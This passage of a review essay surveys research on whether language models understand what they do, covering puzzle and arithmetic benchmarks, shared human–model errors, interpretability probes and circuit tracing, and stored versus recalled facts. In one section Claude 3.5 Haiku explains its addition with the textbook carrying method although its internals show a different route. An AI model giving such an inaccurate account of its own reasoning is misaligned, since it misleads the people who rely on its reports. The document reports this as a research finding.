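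Because competence and performance differ, as discussed earlier, a score may overstate a model's competence if a shortcut produced the right answer, or understate it if something unrelated got in the way. Beger and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison with people, who saw only pictures and might have used the same shortcuts if they had seen the code numbers. The researchers also could not classify about 19 per cent of the rules that people gave for correct answers. When they ran 48 of the puzzles three times, a model's rule fell into the same category all three times in only a little over half the cases, so one run is weak evidence of how a model solves a given puzzle.

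Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, dealt with part of this problem by giving each puzzle ten test grids. They generated 1,600 new puzzles on the same 16 ideas and tested recent models whose parameters anyone can download. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5 per cent of the grids right, but every model solved all ten grids for fewer than 24 per cent of the puzzles.

If a model either found a puzzle's rule and applied it perfectly or failed every grid, it would solve all ten grids in about 63 per cent of the puzzles. If it had the same independent chance of failing each grid, it would solve all ten in 0.635^10, or about 1 per cent, of the puzzles. The real result lies between the two, partly because some puzzles are harder than others. The models may also have found the right rule but made mistakes in applying it (a single wrong cell makes a grid wrong), or found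 a rule that works on only some grids. The scores aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

The same study bears on the claim by Collins and Thorne that models improve because people write down the answers. Qwen3-32B, from the previous generation, got 10.5 per cent of these grids right, and its slightly smaller successor got 63.5 per cent. Nobody had discussed these particular puzzles beforehand, because they did not exist yet. The original ConceptARC has been public since 2023, so practice on similar puzzles may have helped, but people also get better at puzzles through practice.

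### The rise and decline of a famous arithmetic test

For some time the most quoted evidence that models only match patterns came from school arithmetic. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 word problems from GSM8K, a popular test set, into templates with changeable names and numbers. From each template they generated 50 new problems that needed the same steps as the original. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the new problems than on the old. The models did worse still, with accuracy falling by up to 65 per cent, when the researchers added a clause that sounded relevant but wasn't, such as a mention in an apple-counting problem that five of the apples were small. The researchers hypothesised that models cannot perform genuine logical reasoning and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data.

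Even in 2024 the evidence was mixed. Changing the names and numbers made a negligible difference for GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in the study. The paper also offered a more ordinary explanation for the drop in other models, that some of the original problems may have been in the training data. That would make the original scores too high, and the drop would then be little evidence of how the models solve new problems.

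Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the part of the study that changed names and numbers, using 20 of the original models. They mainly criticise the study's statistics. Fifty versions of one problem are not 50 independent pieces of evidence, because a model that finds one version hard will tend to find the others hard. The score on the unaltered problems also rests on only 100 problems, so at an accuracy of 80 per cent it has a standard error of four percentage points, and a small drop can easily be due to chance. They therefore fitted a regression for each model that gives every problem its own baseline difficulty and estimates the effect of changing the names and numbers. The effect was statistically significant in eight of the 20 models.

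Długosz and colleagues also found that the altered problems contained larger numbers, contrary to the original paper's claim that there was no significant increase. Once they allowed for this, the effect was no longer significant in four of the eight models. The remaining causes differed from model to model. Phi-2 could handle the altered problems if it wrote a short program and a computer did the calculation, so its weakness was arithmetic. Gemma-2b could handle them if it first listed the quantities in the problem, which suggests that it had been losing track of which number belonged to what. Only two of the models seemed to depend purely on learned patterns.

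The re-evaluation does not fully rule out pattern matching. An effect that misses significance may still be real, and eight significant results out of 20 is well above the one in 20 that chance alone would produce. The re-evaluation also left out the irrelevant clauses, which had caused the largest falls in accuracy. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) found that padding the problems with harmless filler lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, so the length added by irrelevant clauses cannot explain a large fall.

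The test is now mostly useful for diagnosing small models. In *From Implicit to Explicit* (2026), three small open models still do worse on the altered problems than on the originals, but training aimed at the logical relations in a problem raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on the altered problems from 52.9 to 79.6 per cent. Other papers still repeat the original conclusion. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), which appeared months after the re-evaluation, cites the 2024 study as showing that changing names and numbers significantly reduces performance. Neither study supports applying that claim to the strongest current models, because the 2024 study predates them and the re-evaluation covered only models with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

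### People fail in the same places

All these tests assume that a person who understood the matter would pass. Studdiford and Lupyan checked that assumption with the everyday scenarios described earlier, and people often answered incorrectly. Many of their 433 questions come in pairs that differ in one irrelevant word. For example, if Chicago is north of Ali and Ali turns around, Chicago is still north of Ali. The same is true of a painting, but both people and models did worse with nearby objects such as paintings than with distant cities. People probably did worse because they think of cities by compass direction and of paintings as being to their left or right.

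Inattention does not explain these errors. Later in the session, the researchers gave a second group of participants another try at the questions they had missed. Someone who had missed a question was far more likely to miss it again, and participants wrote out justifications for their wrong answers. The same kinds of question were hard for the models. Across question categories, human accuracy had a correlation of 0.89 with the answers of Gemma-4-12b, the model that most resembled people.

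To find out what produces this resemblance, the researchers intervened inside the models. They looked at attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. For each question they wrote variants that changed the relation that matters (north to south) and variants that changed only the content (painting to mountain). Then they ran the model on the original question but replaced the output of one head with its output from a variant. The effect of the swap is

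Δ = LD(original) − LD(original with the swapped head),

where LD is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one. A head that has a large effect when the content changes is content-sensitive. One that has a large effect when the relation changes is abstraction-sensitive. The models turned out to have both kinds.

When the researchers then switched off the most content-sensitive heads, the model's answers quickly stopped resembling people's. Switching off the abstraction-sensitive heads reduced the resemblance less than switching off heads at random. This pattern held across the 15 models they examined this way. Losing the content-sensitive heads also reduced accuracy more, though the evidence for this is weaker. So the heads that make these models sensitive to irrelevant words seem to contribute to their right answers as well as their wrong ones.

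Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that both people and models do much of their everyday reasoning by matching patterns, which agrees with the research on human expertise. The evidence for models is better because researchers can switch off parts of a model, which they cannot do with a human participant. But that evidence covers only models whose parameters are public. The researchers could not inspect the most accurate models in the study, so it is unknown how those models avoid the common errors.

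Some answers marked as errors may be reasonable. The researchers also asked the earlier question about soup on the table, replacing the soup with other food and drink. When it was coffee, 79 per cent of people answered that it gets colder, but when it was stew, fewer than 1 per cent did. An answer key that marks 99 people in 100 wrong is worth rechecking. People know that stew is heated on a stove, and may reasonably infer that Ali is about to put it there. Readers need this kind of everyday knowledge to understand many ordinary sentences.

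### What a failed test can show

A failed test shows that a model is unreliable on questions of that kind, in that format. To show that the model lacks understanding, researchers also have to rule out other causes that recur in these studies, such as larger numbers, an awkward answer format, an image the model could not read or a doubtful answer key. They can often do this by changing one thing at a time. For example, Phi-2's failures on the altered problems disappeared when a computer did the arithmetic, so they didn't show that the model could not work out the steps. A failure is strong evidence of a gap in understanding if it persists through all such changes and people with the same knowledge pass the same test. None of the studies above meets both conditions for a current leading model.

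The distinction between competence and performance is little help to someone who has to rely on a model's work, because the quality of that work depends on how the model performs. A reviewer can't treat a correct explanation of a rule as proof that the model applied the rule correctly two paragraphs later.

Reviewers are unlikely to notice a model's mistake when they would make the same one for the same reason. A person who believes that the stew gets warmer, for example, will approve a model's answer that it does. The participants were ordinary people answering everyday questions, so the results can't show how often specialists miss errors this way at work.

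## Measurements of what models represent inside

A model can reach a right answer through a rule nobody intended, as o3 did on some ConceptARC puzzles, so answers alone don't show which rule it used. Researchers who have a model's parameters can also record every number it computes on the way to an answer, change some of those numbers partway through, and see what happens to the output.

### Probes, features and interventions

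A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through dozens of layers, each of which adjusts the numbers. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, so an earlier "mud" or "fish" shifts the list for "bank" towards its riverside meaning. Other components combine this information and add associated information from the parameters. The model uses the final list to compute a probability for every possible next token.

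At any layer, the list of numbers marks a point in a space with one dimension per number. Researchers usually assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space, called a feature. If the point lies far along the "antibiotic" direction, the model is strongly representing antibiotics at that moment.

A probe is a simple classifier that tests for one such concept. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model represents that a drug blocks CYP3A4, the enzyme that breaks down simvastatin. They would run the model on sentences about drugs that block it and drugs that don't, save the list of numbers x from one layer each time, and train the probe to tell the two groups apart. A linear probe learns a list of weights w and a constant b, and answers yes when

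w · x + b > 0.

If the probe also sorts new drugs correctly, that layer contains information that separates the two groups.

This evidence is limited because the probe might have learned to detect antibiotics instead of enzyme blocking if most of the blockers in the examples happened to be antibiotics. Even if the probe does detect enzyme blocking, the model may not use that information.

An experiment at Anthropic shows that a concept can be readable inside a model without being used for the task. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 short passages without naming the language. When the passage was in Spanish, they could read the concept "Spanish" inside the model whatever the task, and they replaced it with "French". When the task was to name a famous author in the passage's language, the replacement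 changed the answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish, so it must have been tracking the language in some other form that the replacement did not change.

Replacing a model's internal representation of "Spanish" with its representation of "French" is an intervention. If the output then changes as the concept's meaning predicts, the model was using that representation, which a probe cannot show. But researchers often have to make a representation much stronger than the model ever does by itself. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues made Claude 3.5 Haiku produce synonyms instead of antonyms, but only by setting the synonym features to several times their normal strength. Such an intervention may reveal more about what a model can be made to do than about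 what it ordinarily does. Comparing it with an equally strong change in an unrelated direction helps to rule this out.

Probes find only what researchers think to look for. Individual neurons are little help in finding the rest, because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to untangle the concepts. It converts the list x into a much longer list f, then tries to rebuild x from f:

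f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), x̂ = W₂f + b₂,

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λΣfᵢ. The first term rewards an accurate copy, and the second penalises every active entry, so only a few entries of f stay above zero for any given text. Researchers then look at the texts that activate an entry most strongly and give it a label, such as "Golden Gate Bridge".

Heap and colleagues (2025) found that the method produces features that look interpretable even in a network with random parameters, which has learned nothing. A feature's label can therefore be wrong even if it looks convincing, so researchers need to test it by changing the feature and checking how the model's output changes.

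### Concepts

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz treat understanding as grasping connections and sort the findings into three tiers. A model has conceptual understanding if it connects the different appearances of one thing, state-of-the-world understanding if it connects things as they are connected in the world, and principled understanding if it has found a rule that unifies many facts.

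Templeton and colleagues (2024) found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that represents the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature became active when the model received a picture of the bridge or text, in several languages, that described it without naming it. Other landmarks could activate the feature weakly, but it reached its highest values only for this bridge. When Anthropic fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model answered a question about its physical form with "I am the Golden Gate Bridge".

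We would not expect a system that stored only strings of words to represent a photograph and a French sentence in the same way. Lindsey and colleagues found similar overlap for more abstract concepts when they had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete the same sentence about the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Largely the same features were active in all three languages. When they replaced the antonym features with synonym features taken from an English prompt, the French and Chinese answers also changed to synonyms, each in the right language.

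A model that represents a concept may still fail to use it correctly. GPT-4o presumably represented rhyme in some form, since it could judge that two words didn't rhyme, yet it could still offer them as a rhyme. Finding a feature shows that a model has a concept available, but whether the model applies the concept when needed must be tested separately.

### States of the world

A model that has concepts might still represent facts about the world falsely or in a jumbled way. Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) trained linear probes on Meta's Llama-2 and found directions in its activations for latitude, longitude and particular historical periods. Although it had learned from text, the model had apparently arranged places and dates in roughly their real order. But a model does not necessarily use information that a probe can read, as the Spanish passage showed.

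The evidence is stronger for a small model that plays the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, so the list of moves doesn't directly give the colour of the disc on any square.

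Li and colleagues (2023) trained Othello-GPT, a network of the GPT-2 type, on lists of Othello moves without showing it the board or the rules. It learned to predict legal moves almost without error, even in games that began with an opening the researchers had excluded from its training data. About a quarter of all possible games begin with that opening.

The researchers then trained probes to read the state of each square from inside the network. Linear probes for "black" and "white" did badly. More complex probes had error rates as low as 1.7 per cent, but a complex probe might compute the board from information about the moves. Nanda and colleagues (2023) resolved this doubt by training linear probes for "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move. These were almost perfectly accurate, which showed that the earlier linear probes had failed because they were trained on the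 wrong concepts.

Both teams also changed the colour of a disc in the network's internal board, or erased the disc. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board but illegal on the real one, which is hard to explain if it only continued familiar sequences of moves.

Othello is a very favourable case, though, because it has 64 squares, three possible states for each, and no hidden information. Even there, the network relied less on its internal representation of the board in the last few moves of a game, perhaps because simpler clues are enough when few squares are empty.

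### Principles

The most complete account of a rule learned by a network is for addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 55 + 71 = 126, which leaves 13. Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer network on part of the table of such sums and tested it on the rest.

The network soon got every training example right but did poorly on unseen sums, as one would expect if it was memorising. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, its accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this kind of delayed jump grokking.

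By examining the parameters, Nanda and colleagues worked out what the network had learned. It turns each number a into an angle, 2πka/113, and represents the angle by its cosine and sine. To add two numbers, it combines their angles x and y with identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y
sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The remainder takes care of itself, because a point that goes past a full turn comes round again. Finally, the network gives every candidate answer c a score,

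score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

which is highest when c is the correct remainder.

The sum runs over several values of k, called frequencies, because one is not enough. With k = 1, 13, the right answer to 55 + 71, scores 1, but the wrong answer 14 scores 0.998, too close for a reliable choice. With k = 28, the score of 14 falls to 0.01, but 17 scores 0.998. The network used five frequencies that give high scores to different wrong answers, so only 13 scored highly on all of them.

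Nanda and colleagues also tracked how the network moved from memorised answers to the rule. At various points in training, they tested it with the parts that do the trigonometry switched off, leaving only memory, and then with everything else switched off, leaving only the rule. The rule had formed well before the jump in accuracy. The jump came when training removed the memorised answers, which had been interfering with the rule.

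A table of stored answers cannot give the answer to a sum it doesn't contain, so this network did not just match new questions to old ones. But the conditions were unusual, because the network had only one task and its training included a penalty on large parameters, which favours compact solutions. Grokking occurred only with this penalty. Beckmann and Queloz also point out that the rule was fixed once training ended, and that finding a new rule while solving a problem, as puzzles like those in ConceptARC require, is a different ability.

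### Following several steps in a working model

*Circuit Tracing* (2025) describes a method Anthropic developed to trace reasoning in a commercial model. Researchers build a replacement model that imitates the original but uses features people can label. They then draw a graph of how those features influence one another on a given prompt. The graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, so they test it by intervening in that model.

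Lindsey and colleagues used the method on an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state that Dallas is in, which Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "Austin". The model might have stored that sentence or worked out the answer through Texas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced Texas with California, it answered "Sacramento".

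So the model did take the intermediate step. The graph also contained a shortcut that skipped it, and both routes contributed to the answer. It is uncertain how common such clear cases are, because the method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts Lindsey and colleagues tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes.

The 2026 study by Gurnee and colleagues tested intermediate steps on a larger scale, with a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, they measured how a small change in the model's numbers there, h_ℓ, affects the numbers at the final layer, and averaged the result over a thousand texts:

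J_ℓ = E[∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ].

Multiplying the model's state at that layer by J_ℓ and then applying the model's usual last step gives a ranked list of words. The state makes the model more likely to produce these words, now or later in the text.

On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list included "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, the replacement produced the predicted new answer in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

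Swapping the animals took effect at an earlier layer than swapping the numbers did, which suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then looks up how many legs it has. This makes it less likely that the direction for "ant" already contains some of the direction for "6" and that the swap simply inserts the answer.

The researchers also tested whether the model uses one representation for many purposes. Replacing its representation of "France" with that of "China" changed its answers about the capital, the language and the continent. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, animals, months and numbers, the swap worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and worst for numbers. The model may handle small numbers in another way, or the lens may miss how the model represents them, since it can name only concepts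 that correspond to a single token.

Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the ten strongest concepts that the lens found at each token, except for words the model was about to write. Accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero under the heaviest suppression, but scores on the MMLU exam questions barely changed. A model can therefore keep its exam scores while losing most of its ability to combine facts without writing out the steps. Writing out the steps made up for part of the loss on school mathematics problems, presumably because the model could then read its intermediate results in its own text.

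The "global workspace" in the study's title refers to a theory of consciousness. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache discuss the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), but the evidence about multi-step reasoning doesn't depend on the comparison. Outside replication matters more because Anthropic was studying its own models. *J-Space*, an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, makes a start by reproducing a small example on an open model.

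### Good predictions from a faulty map

Other experiments have found models that predict well without coherently representing what they predict. Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained models on taxi journeys in Manhattan. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) recount in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* that the models predicted the next step almost perfectly but often failed to capture the street network as a whole. They produced impossible routes and performed much worse after small disturbances to a journey.

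Zhong and colleagues looked for internal maps in small models trained on artificial street networks. These models found valid routes about 97 per cent of the time. If a model represents its position and destination, two journeys that have reached the same place and have the same destination should produce similar internal states. On a scale where 1 means two states point in the same direction, such pairs averaged only 0.22, compared with 0.03 for unrelated pairs. Training the models to predict several steps ahead, while tying those predictions to the states that actually followed, raised the figure to 0.38. Low similarity doesn't prove that a model has no map, because its states may also record how each journey began. But a model that relied on position and destination alone would score much higher.

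In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and other colleagues reported a similar failure in physics. They trained a model to predict planets' orbits, which it did accurately. When they adapted it to new tasks that depended on Newton's laws, it didn't apply those laws but behaved as if it had learned separate rules of thumb for each task.

The difference from Othello-GPT may come from what the training rewarded. Whether a move in Othello is legal depends on the colour of discs across the board, so a mistake in the model's internal board soon causes a wrong prediction. Knowledge of the nearby streets and common routes is usually enough to predict a taxi's next turn. An error in the map matters only on a detour, and detours are rare in the training data.

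Models also use rules of thumb in tasks they do well. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the sum at about 92. Another, working like a memorised table, supplied the final digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. This method can produce an answer that has the right last digit but is wrong by exactly ten. An estimate of 88, for example, would have led to 85, the nearest number ending in 5.

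When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the textbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The graph showed no sign of that method. The model had learned to explain addition separately from learning to do it, so asking a model how it reached an answer is not a reliable way to find out.

Still, the features were more general than "rule of thumb" suggests. The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in a list of scientific references, where the model was about to give the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal began was 1959, and 1959 plus 36 is 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. The model had memorised a small addition table and could use it where the text didn't mention addition.

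Othello-GPT's internal board also rests partly on local rules. Lin and colleagues (2024) found that some of its components update particular squares only when a certain move is played and the neighbouring squares are in a certain state. Others track how far the game has gone and favour moves that are common late in the game. So the same network can be described both as having an accurate internal board and as a collection of special-purpose rules. The distinction matters in practice for positions that the rules don't cover.

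### How rules and shortcuts share one model

Beckmann and Queloz call a language model a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work in parallel. Training keeps whatever improves prediction. In the small arithmetic network, the penalty on large parameters eventually removed the memorised answers. But a large model has enough capacity that a general rule, a rough shortcut and a stored sentence can all remain and contribute to the same answer, as the two routes to "Austin" did.

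A model's better mechanism does not always determine its answer. Beckmann and Queloz describe research on syllogisms, arguments in which a conclusion follows from two premises. The researchers found a circuit that processed the logical form correctly, but other mechanisms that responded to the content could override it. The models were therefore less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises sounded absurd. This is consistent with Studdiford and Lupyan's finding that content-sensitive attention heads contributed to both right and wrong answers.

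Merullo and colleagues (2025) found experimental evidence that language models use partly separate mechanisms for knowledge and reasoning. They identified parameters that matter for many texts and others that matter for only a few. Removing the second group reduced the models' ability to recite training text and answer factual questions from memory, but largely preserved their logical reasoning and their ability to answer from a supplied document.

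Beckmann and Queloz conclude that we can't tell from even broad success whether a model relies on a unifying principle or on many shortcuts, and that models therefore don't deserve the trust we give to people, who can override their own shortcuts. The first claim is well supported. The contrast with people is less certain, because participants in Studdiford and Lupyan's study tended to repeat their mistakes when given a second chance.

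### What is known about specialist fields

Most of the evidence so far concerns games, arithmetic and general knowledge. The evidence closest to professional work comes from four short medical cases that Lindsey and colleagues gave to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the main one, a woman 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a headache, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. The model had to choose one other symptom to ask about and chose visual disturbances.

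The model's question about vision is a good one because the symptoms suggest pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that can affect vision. The prompt never mentioned pre-eclampsia, but features for it were active inside the model, and pregnancy and blood pressure contributed most to activating them. Features for gallbladder and bile-duct disease, a reasonable alternative diagnosis, were also active. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model instead asked about loss of appetite, which would fit gallbladder or bile-duct disease.

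The model had formed a diagnosis and used it to choose the question. Lindsey and colleagues stress that this was a textbook case. In another of the four cases, a man had swollen ankles and had become tired and breathless over a month, and the model sensibly asked about chest pain. The graph for this case was harder to read, and the researchers could not tell whether the model had weighed heart failure against a blocked artery or had reached the question by association. A doctor who saw only the two questions would have no reason to trust one more than the other.

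The same study found an internal signal for the limits of the model's knowledge, which is relevant to Cash and Oppenheimer's claim that chatbots get no warning of their errors. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features that lead to "I can't answer" are active by default, and features for familiar names switch them off. When the researchers activated the "familiar" features for an invented person, the model made up a sport that he played. The signal can also fail without such intervention. When asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write, because his name was familiar enough to weaken the default refusal even though the model didn't know the answer. If this mechanism is general, invented details are a particular risk for well-known drugs, cases and authors, which reviewers may be least likely to suspect.

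It is also uncertain how far results from closed worlds carry over to open ones. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to predict what happens next in text-based simulations. A 7-billion-parameter model predicted the next state correctly 99.9 per cent of the time in a simulated household with fixed rules, but 79 per cent of the time in a simulated online shop with varied products and search results. The researchers also had AI agents plan whole tasks inside the model's simulation, then carried out the same actions in the real environment. In the household, these plans succeeded 96 per cent as often as the agents usually did there, but in the shop only 67 per cent as often. The prediction test required an exact match for each state, which is a harsh standard for a shop with many possible results, but the plans also failed more often in the shop. Medicine and law have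 some fixed rules, like the household, and a lot of variety, like the shop.

None of these studies measured how often a model uses sound principles in a profession's ordinary cases, or whether its internal workings predict which cases it gets wrong. For the simvastatin question, researchers would have to find how the model represents enzyme blocking, alter that representation, and check whether the answers change for the many other drugs that CYP3A4 breaks down, including ones textbooks rarely mention. If only the answers about simvastatin changed, the model would have stored a fact about one drug without learning to apply the principle.

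## Facts that models store but fail to produce

A model that answers wrongly may have stored the fact but failed to recall it. A wrong answer alone therefore can't establish the first claim in the popular answer, that the knowledge is absent. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separated missing knowledge from failed recall using only the models' answers, so its method also works on commercial models whose parameters are secret.

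### Testing storage and recall separately

The researchers took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in training data. One was that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To test whether a model had stored (or encoded) a fact, they gave it the article's text up to where the answer appears, then had it continue the text or answer a question about what came next. This recreates the conditions in which the model would have learned the fact.

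To test recall, they took the article away and asked four questions. Two were direct, such as where Oasis played its first gig, and two were reversed, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. They put every question to the model eight times. Let g(q) be the share of its answers to question q that were right, leaving out the few that could not be graded. Then

- the model encodes the fact if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of the two storage tests;
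- the model knows the fact if g(q) > 0.5 for all four recall questions.

The researchers ran the recall questions with and without step-by-step reasoning, which they call thinking. They ran the storage tests only without it, so that a model could not work out the answer from other facts. The results sort each fact into one of five profiles:

| Profile | Stored | Known without thinking | Known with thinking |
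|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | no | no | no |
| Recall failure | yes | no | no |
| Direct recall | yes | yes | not needed |
| Recall with thinking | yes | no | yes |
| Inference without encoding | no | no | yes |

In the last profile, the model has probably deduced or guessed the answer, though the storage tests may also have missed something.

Of the 13 models tested, the strongest, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. They failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent without thinking and 11 to 12 per cent with thinking. Increasing model size improved storage more than recall. Among Google's open Gemma 3 models, failures to store facts fell from 85 per cent in the smallest to 23 per cent in the largest, while recall failures made up a growing share of the errors.

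The literal claim that the knowledge is absent is therefore false for these facts. The gap between storage and recall is partly due to the definitions, because a fact counts as stored if the model passes one of two tests, but as not known if it fails even one of four. A less strict standard gives a smaller gap. GPT-5 could answer the direct questions for 82.9 per cent of the facts it had stored, but failures of recall still far outnumbered failures of storage.

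### Rare facts and reversed questions

Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro had stored most of the obscure facts they tested but often couldn't recall them directly. Researchers have usually assumed that models do worse on obscure facts because they never stored them. The study compared facts from the least-read fifth of the Wikipedia pages it used with facts from the most-read fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 per cent of the obscure facts and 99.5 per cent of the popular ones. Of the facts it had stored, it could directly recall 63.3 per cent of the obscure ones and 84.6 per cent of the popular ones.

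Reversed questions were also harder. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of stored facts on direct questions but 74 per cent on reversed ones. Earlier researchers named this the reversal curse and often explained it by saying that models learn a connection in only one direction. Calderon and colleagues doubt this, because reversed questions were no harder than direct ones when the model could choose from four answers. But a one-way connection could also explain that result, because a model that sees "Oasis" among the options can start from the band and check where it first played. Either way, a model may recognise an answer that it could not produce.

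Professionals often have to ask questions in the reverse direction. A drug reference lists each drug's side effects, but a doctor may start from a symptom and want to know which drug could be causing it. If the Wikipedia result carries over to medicine, a model that learned from the reference will be worse at answering the doctor's question than at listing a drug's side effects.

Wording mattered less. The researchers found no significant difference in 104 comparisons between questions that stayed close to Wikipedia's text and natural rewordings. This is evidence that the models can do more than recite the article. It also qualifies the advice to reword a failed question. A model may still produce a particular fact under one wording and not the other, but neither kind of wording was harder overall.

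Thinking helped most where recall was weakest. It cut GPT-5's gap between direct and reversed questions from nine percentage points to two. Models trained to reason recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, compared with only 5 to 20 per cent of the facts they had not stored. The questions required little deduction, so the researchers think the text a model writes while thinking mainly helps it find the fact, much as a person may recover a forgotten name by thinking about related things.

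### Answers that never come out

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for stored answers inside three open models with seven to nine billion parameters. They asked about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and collected 1,000 answers to each from every model. They then scored each distinct answer in several ways. Some scores used only the model's output, such as the probability of writing that answer. Another came from a probe that read the model's internal state and estimated whether the answer was correct. For any scoring method, the model's knowledge on a question is

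K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer).

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" about 0.01. Pairing each of the two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") with each of four wrong ones gave eight pairs. The output probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in three pairs, so K was 3/8. The probe ranked it higher in all eight.

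On average, the probe detected 40 per cent more knowledge than the best score based on output, though the difference was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama. When a model had not produced the reference answer, the researchers added it to the candidates by hand. In 9 per cent of questions (7.2 per cent by a stricter count), the probe ranked this answer above every wrong one, though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

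Such knowledge is real in that something in the model distinguishes the right answer, but it is of little use to people who can only ask the model questions. Even using the probe to choose the best of 1,000 answers raised accuracy only from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent. The models were small, and Gekhman and colleagues did not test whether the effect shrinks in larger ones.

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, October 2026) suggests that recall can fail at the first token of an answer. The researchers gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them finish it. For answers of at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. A random first token made the models less accurate.

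The first token of the right answer may act as a hint, just as someone who learns that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris. The researchers therefore also gave four of the models a wrong first token of the same type and about equally probable to the model, such as "L" for London. Both the right and wrong tokens usually changed the answer. But the models continued the right token more confidently than the wrong one in 60 to 67 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. This modest preference is evidence of stored knowledge, but some of the corrections probably came from the hint.

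The models could rarely find the right start by themselves. When the researchers had Llama-3.1 8B try 36 different first characters, it usually continued its own wrong answer more confidently than the right one. Its uncertainty was highest at the first token and then dropped sharply, so a wrong answer can read smoothly after its first word.

### A test on patents

All these facts are short and public. Results on them are no evidence about the unpublished know-how that some critics consider the most valuable part of expertise, and little evidence about whether a model uses the right fact in a long task. Wu, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to specialist work in *The Missing vs. Unused Knowledge Hypothesis for Language Model Bottlenecks*. They showed models pairs of patents with very similar texts and asked whether both described the same invention. The correct answer was always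 no, because the US patent office had granted each patent separately.

Llama 3.1 8B wrongly answered yes for about 70 per cent of 5,000 patent pairs. Wu and colleagues then had the model write six questions about each patent, the answers to which would help it decide. Just seeing the questions helped a little. Answering them from its own knowledge helped much more, and answers based on research papers added a smaller gain. They conclude that the model already had most of the knowledge it needed but had not been using it.

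That conclusion is plausible but uncertain. Since the patents in every pair were different, anything that makes a model say "different" more often will raise its score, and a page of separate notes on each patent might do that without improving the model's understanding. Also, if the search retrieved the wrong papers, the comparison would make missing knowledge look less important than it is.

The same study shows more clearly that the wording of a question can affect how well a model appears to perform. Most of the models appeared to do very well when asked whether the patents were different, but Mistral 7B still tended to say yes when asked whether they were the same. Two stronger models, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o mini, were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

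### Why models guess

When a model can't recall a fact, it often produces a hallucination, a plausible falsehood stated with confidence, instead of saying that it can't recall the fact. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that a widely used chatbot gave three different titles for the researcher Adam Tauman Kalai's PhD dissertation, all of them wrong.

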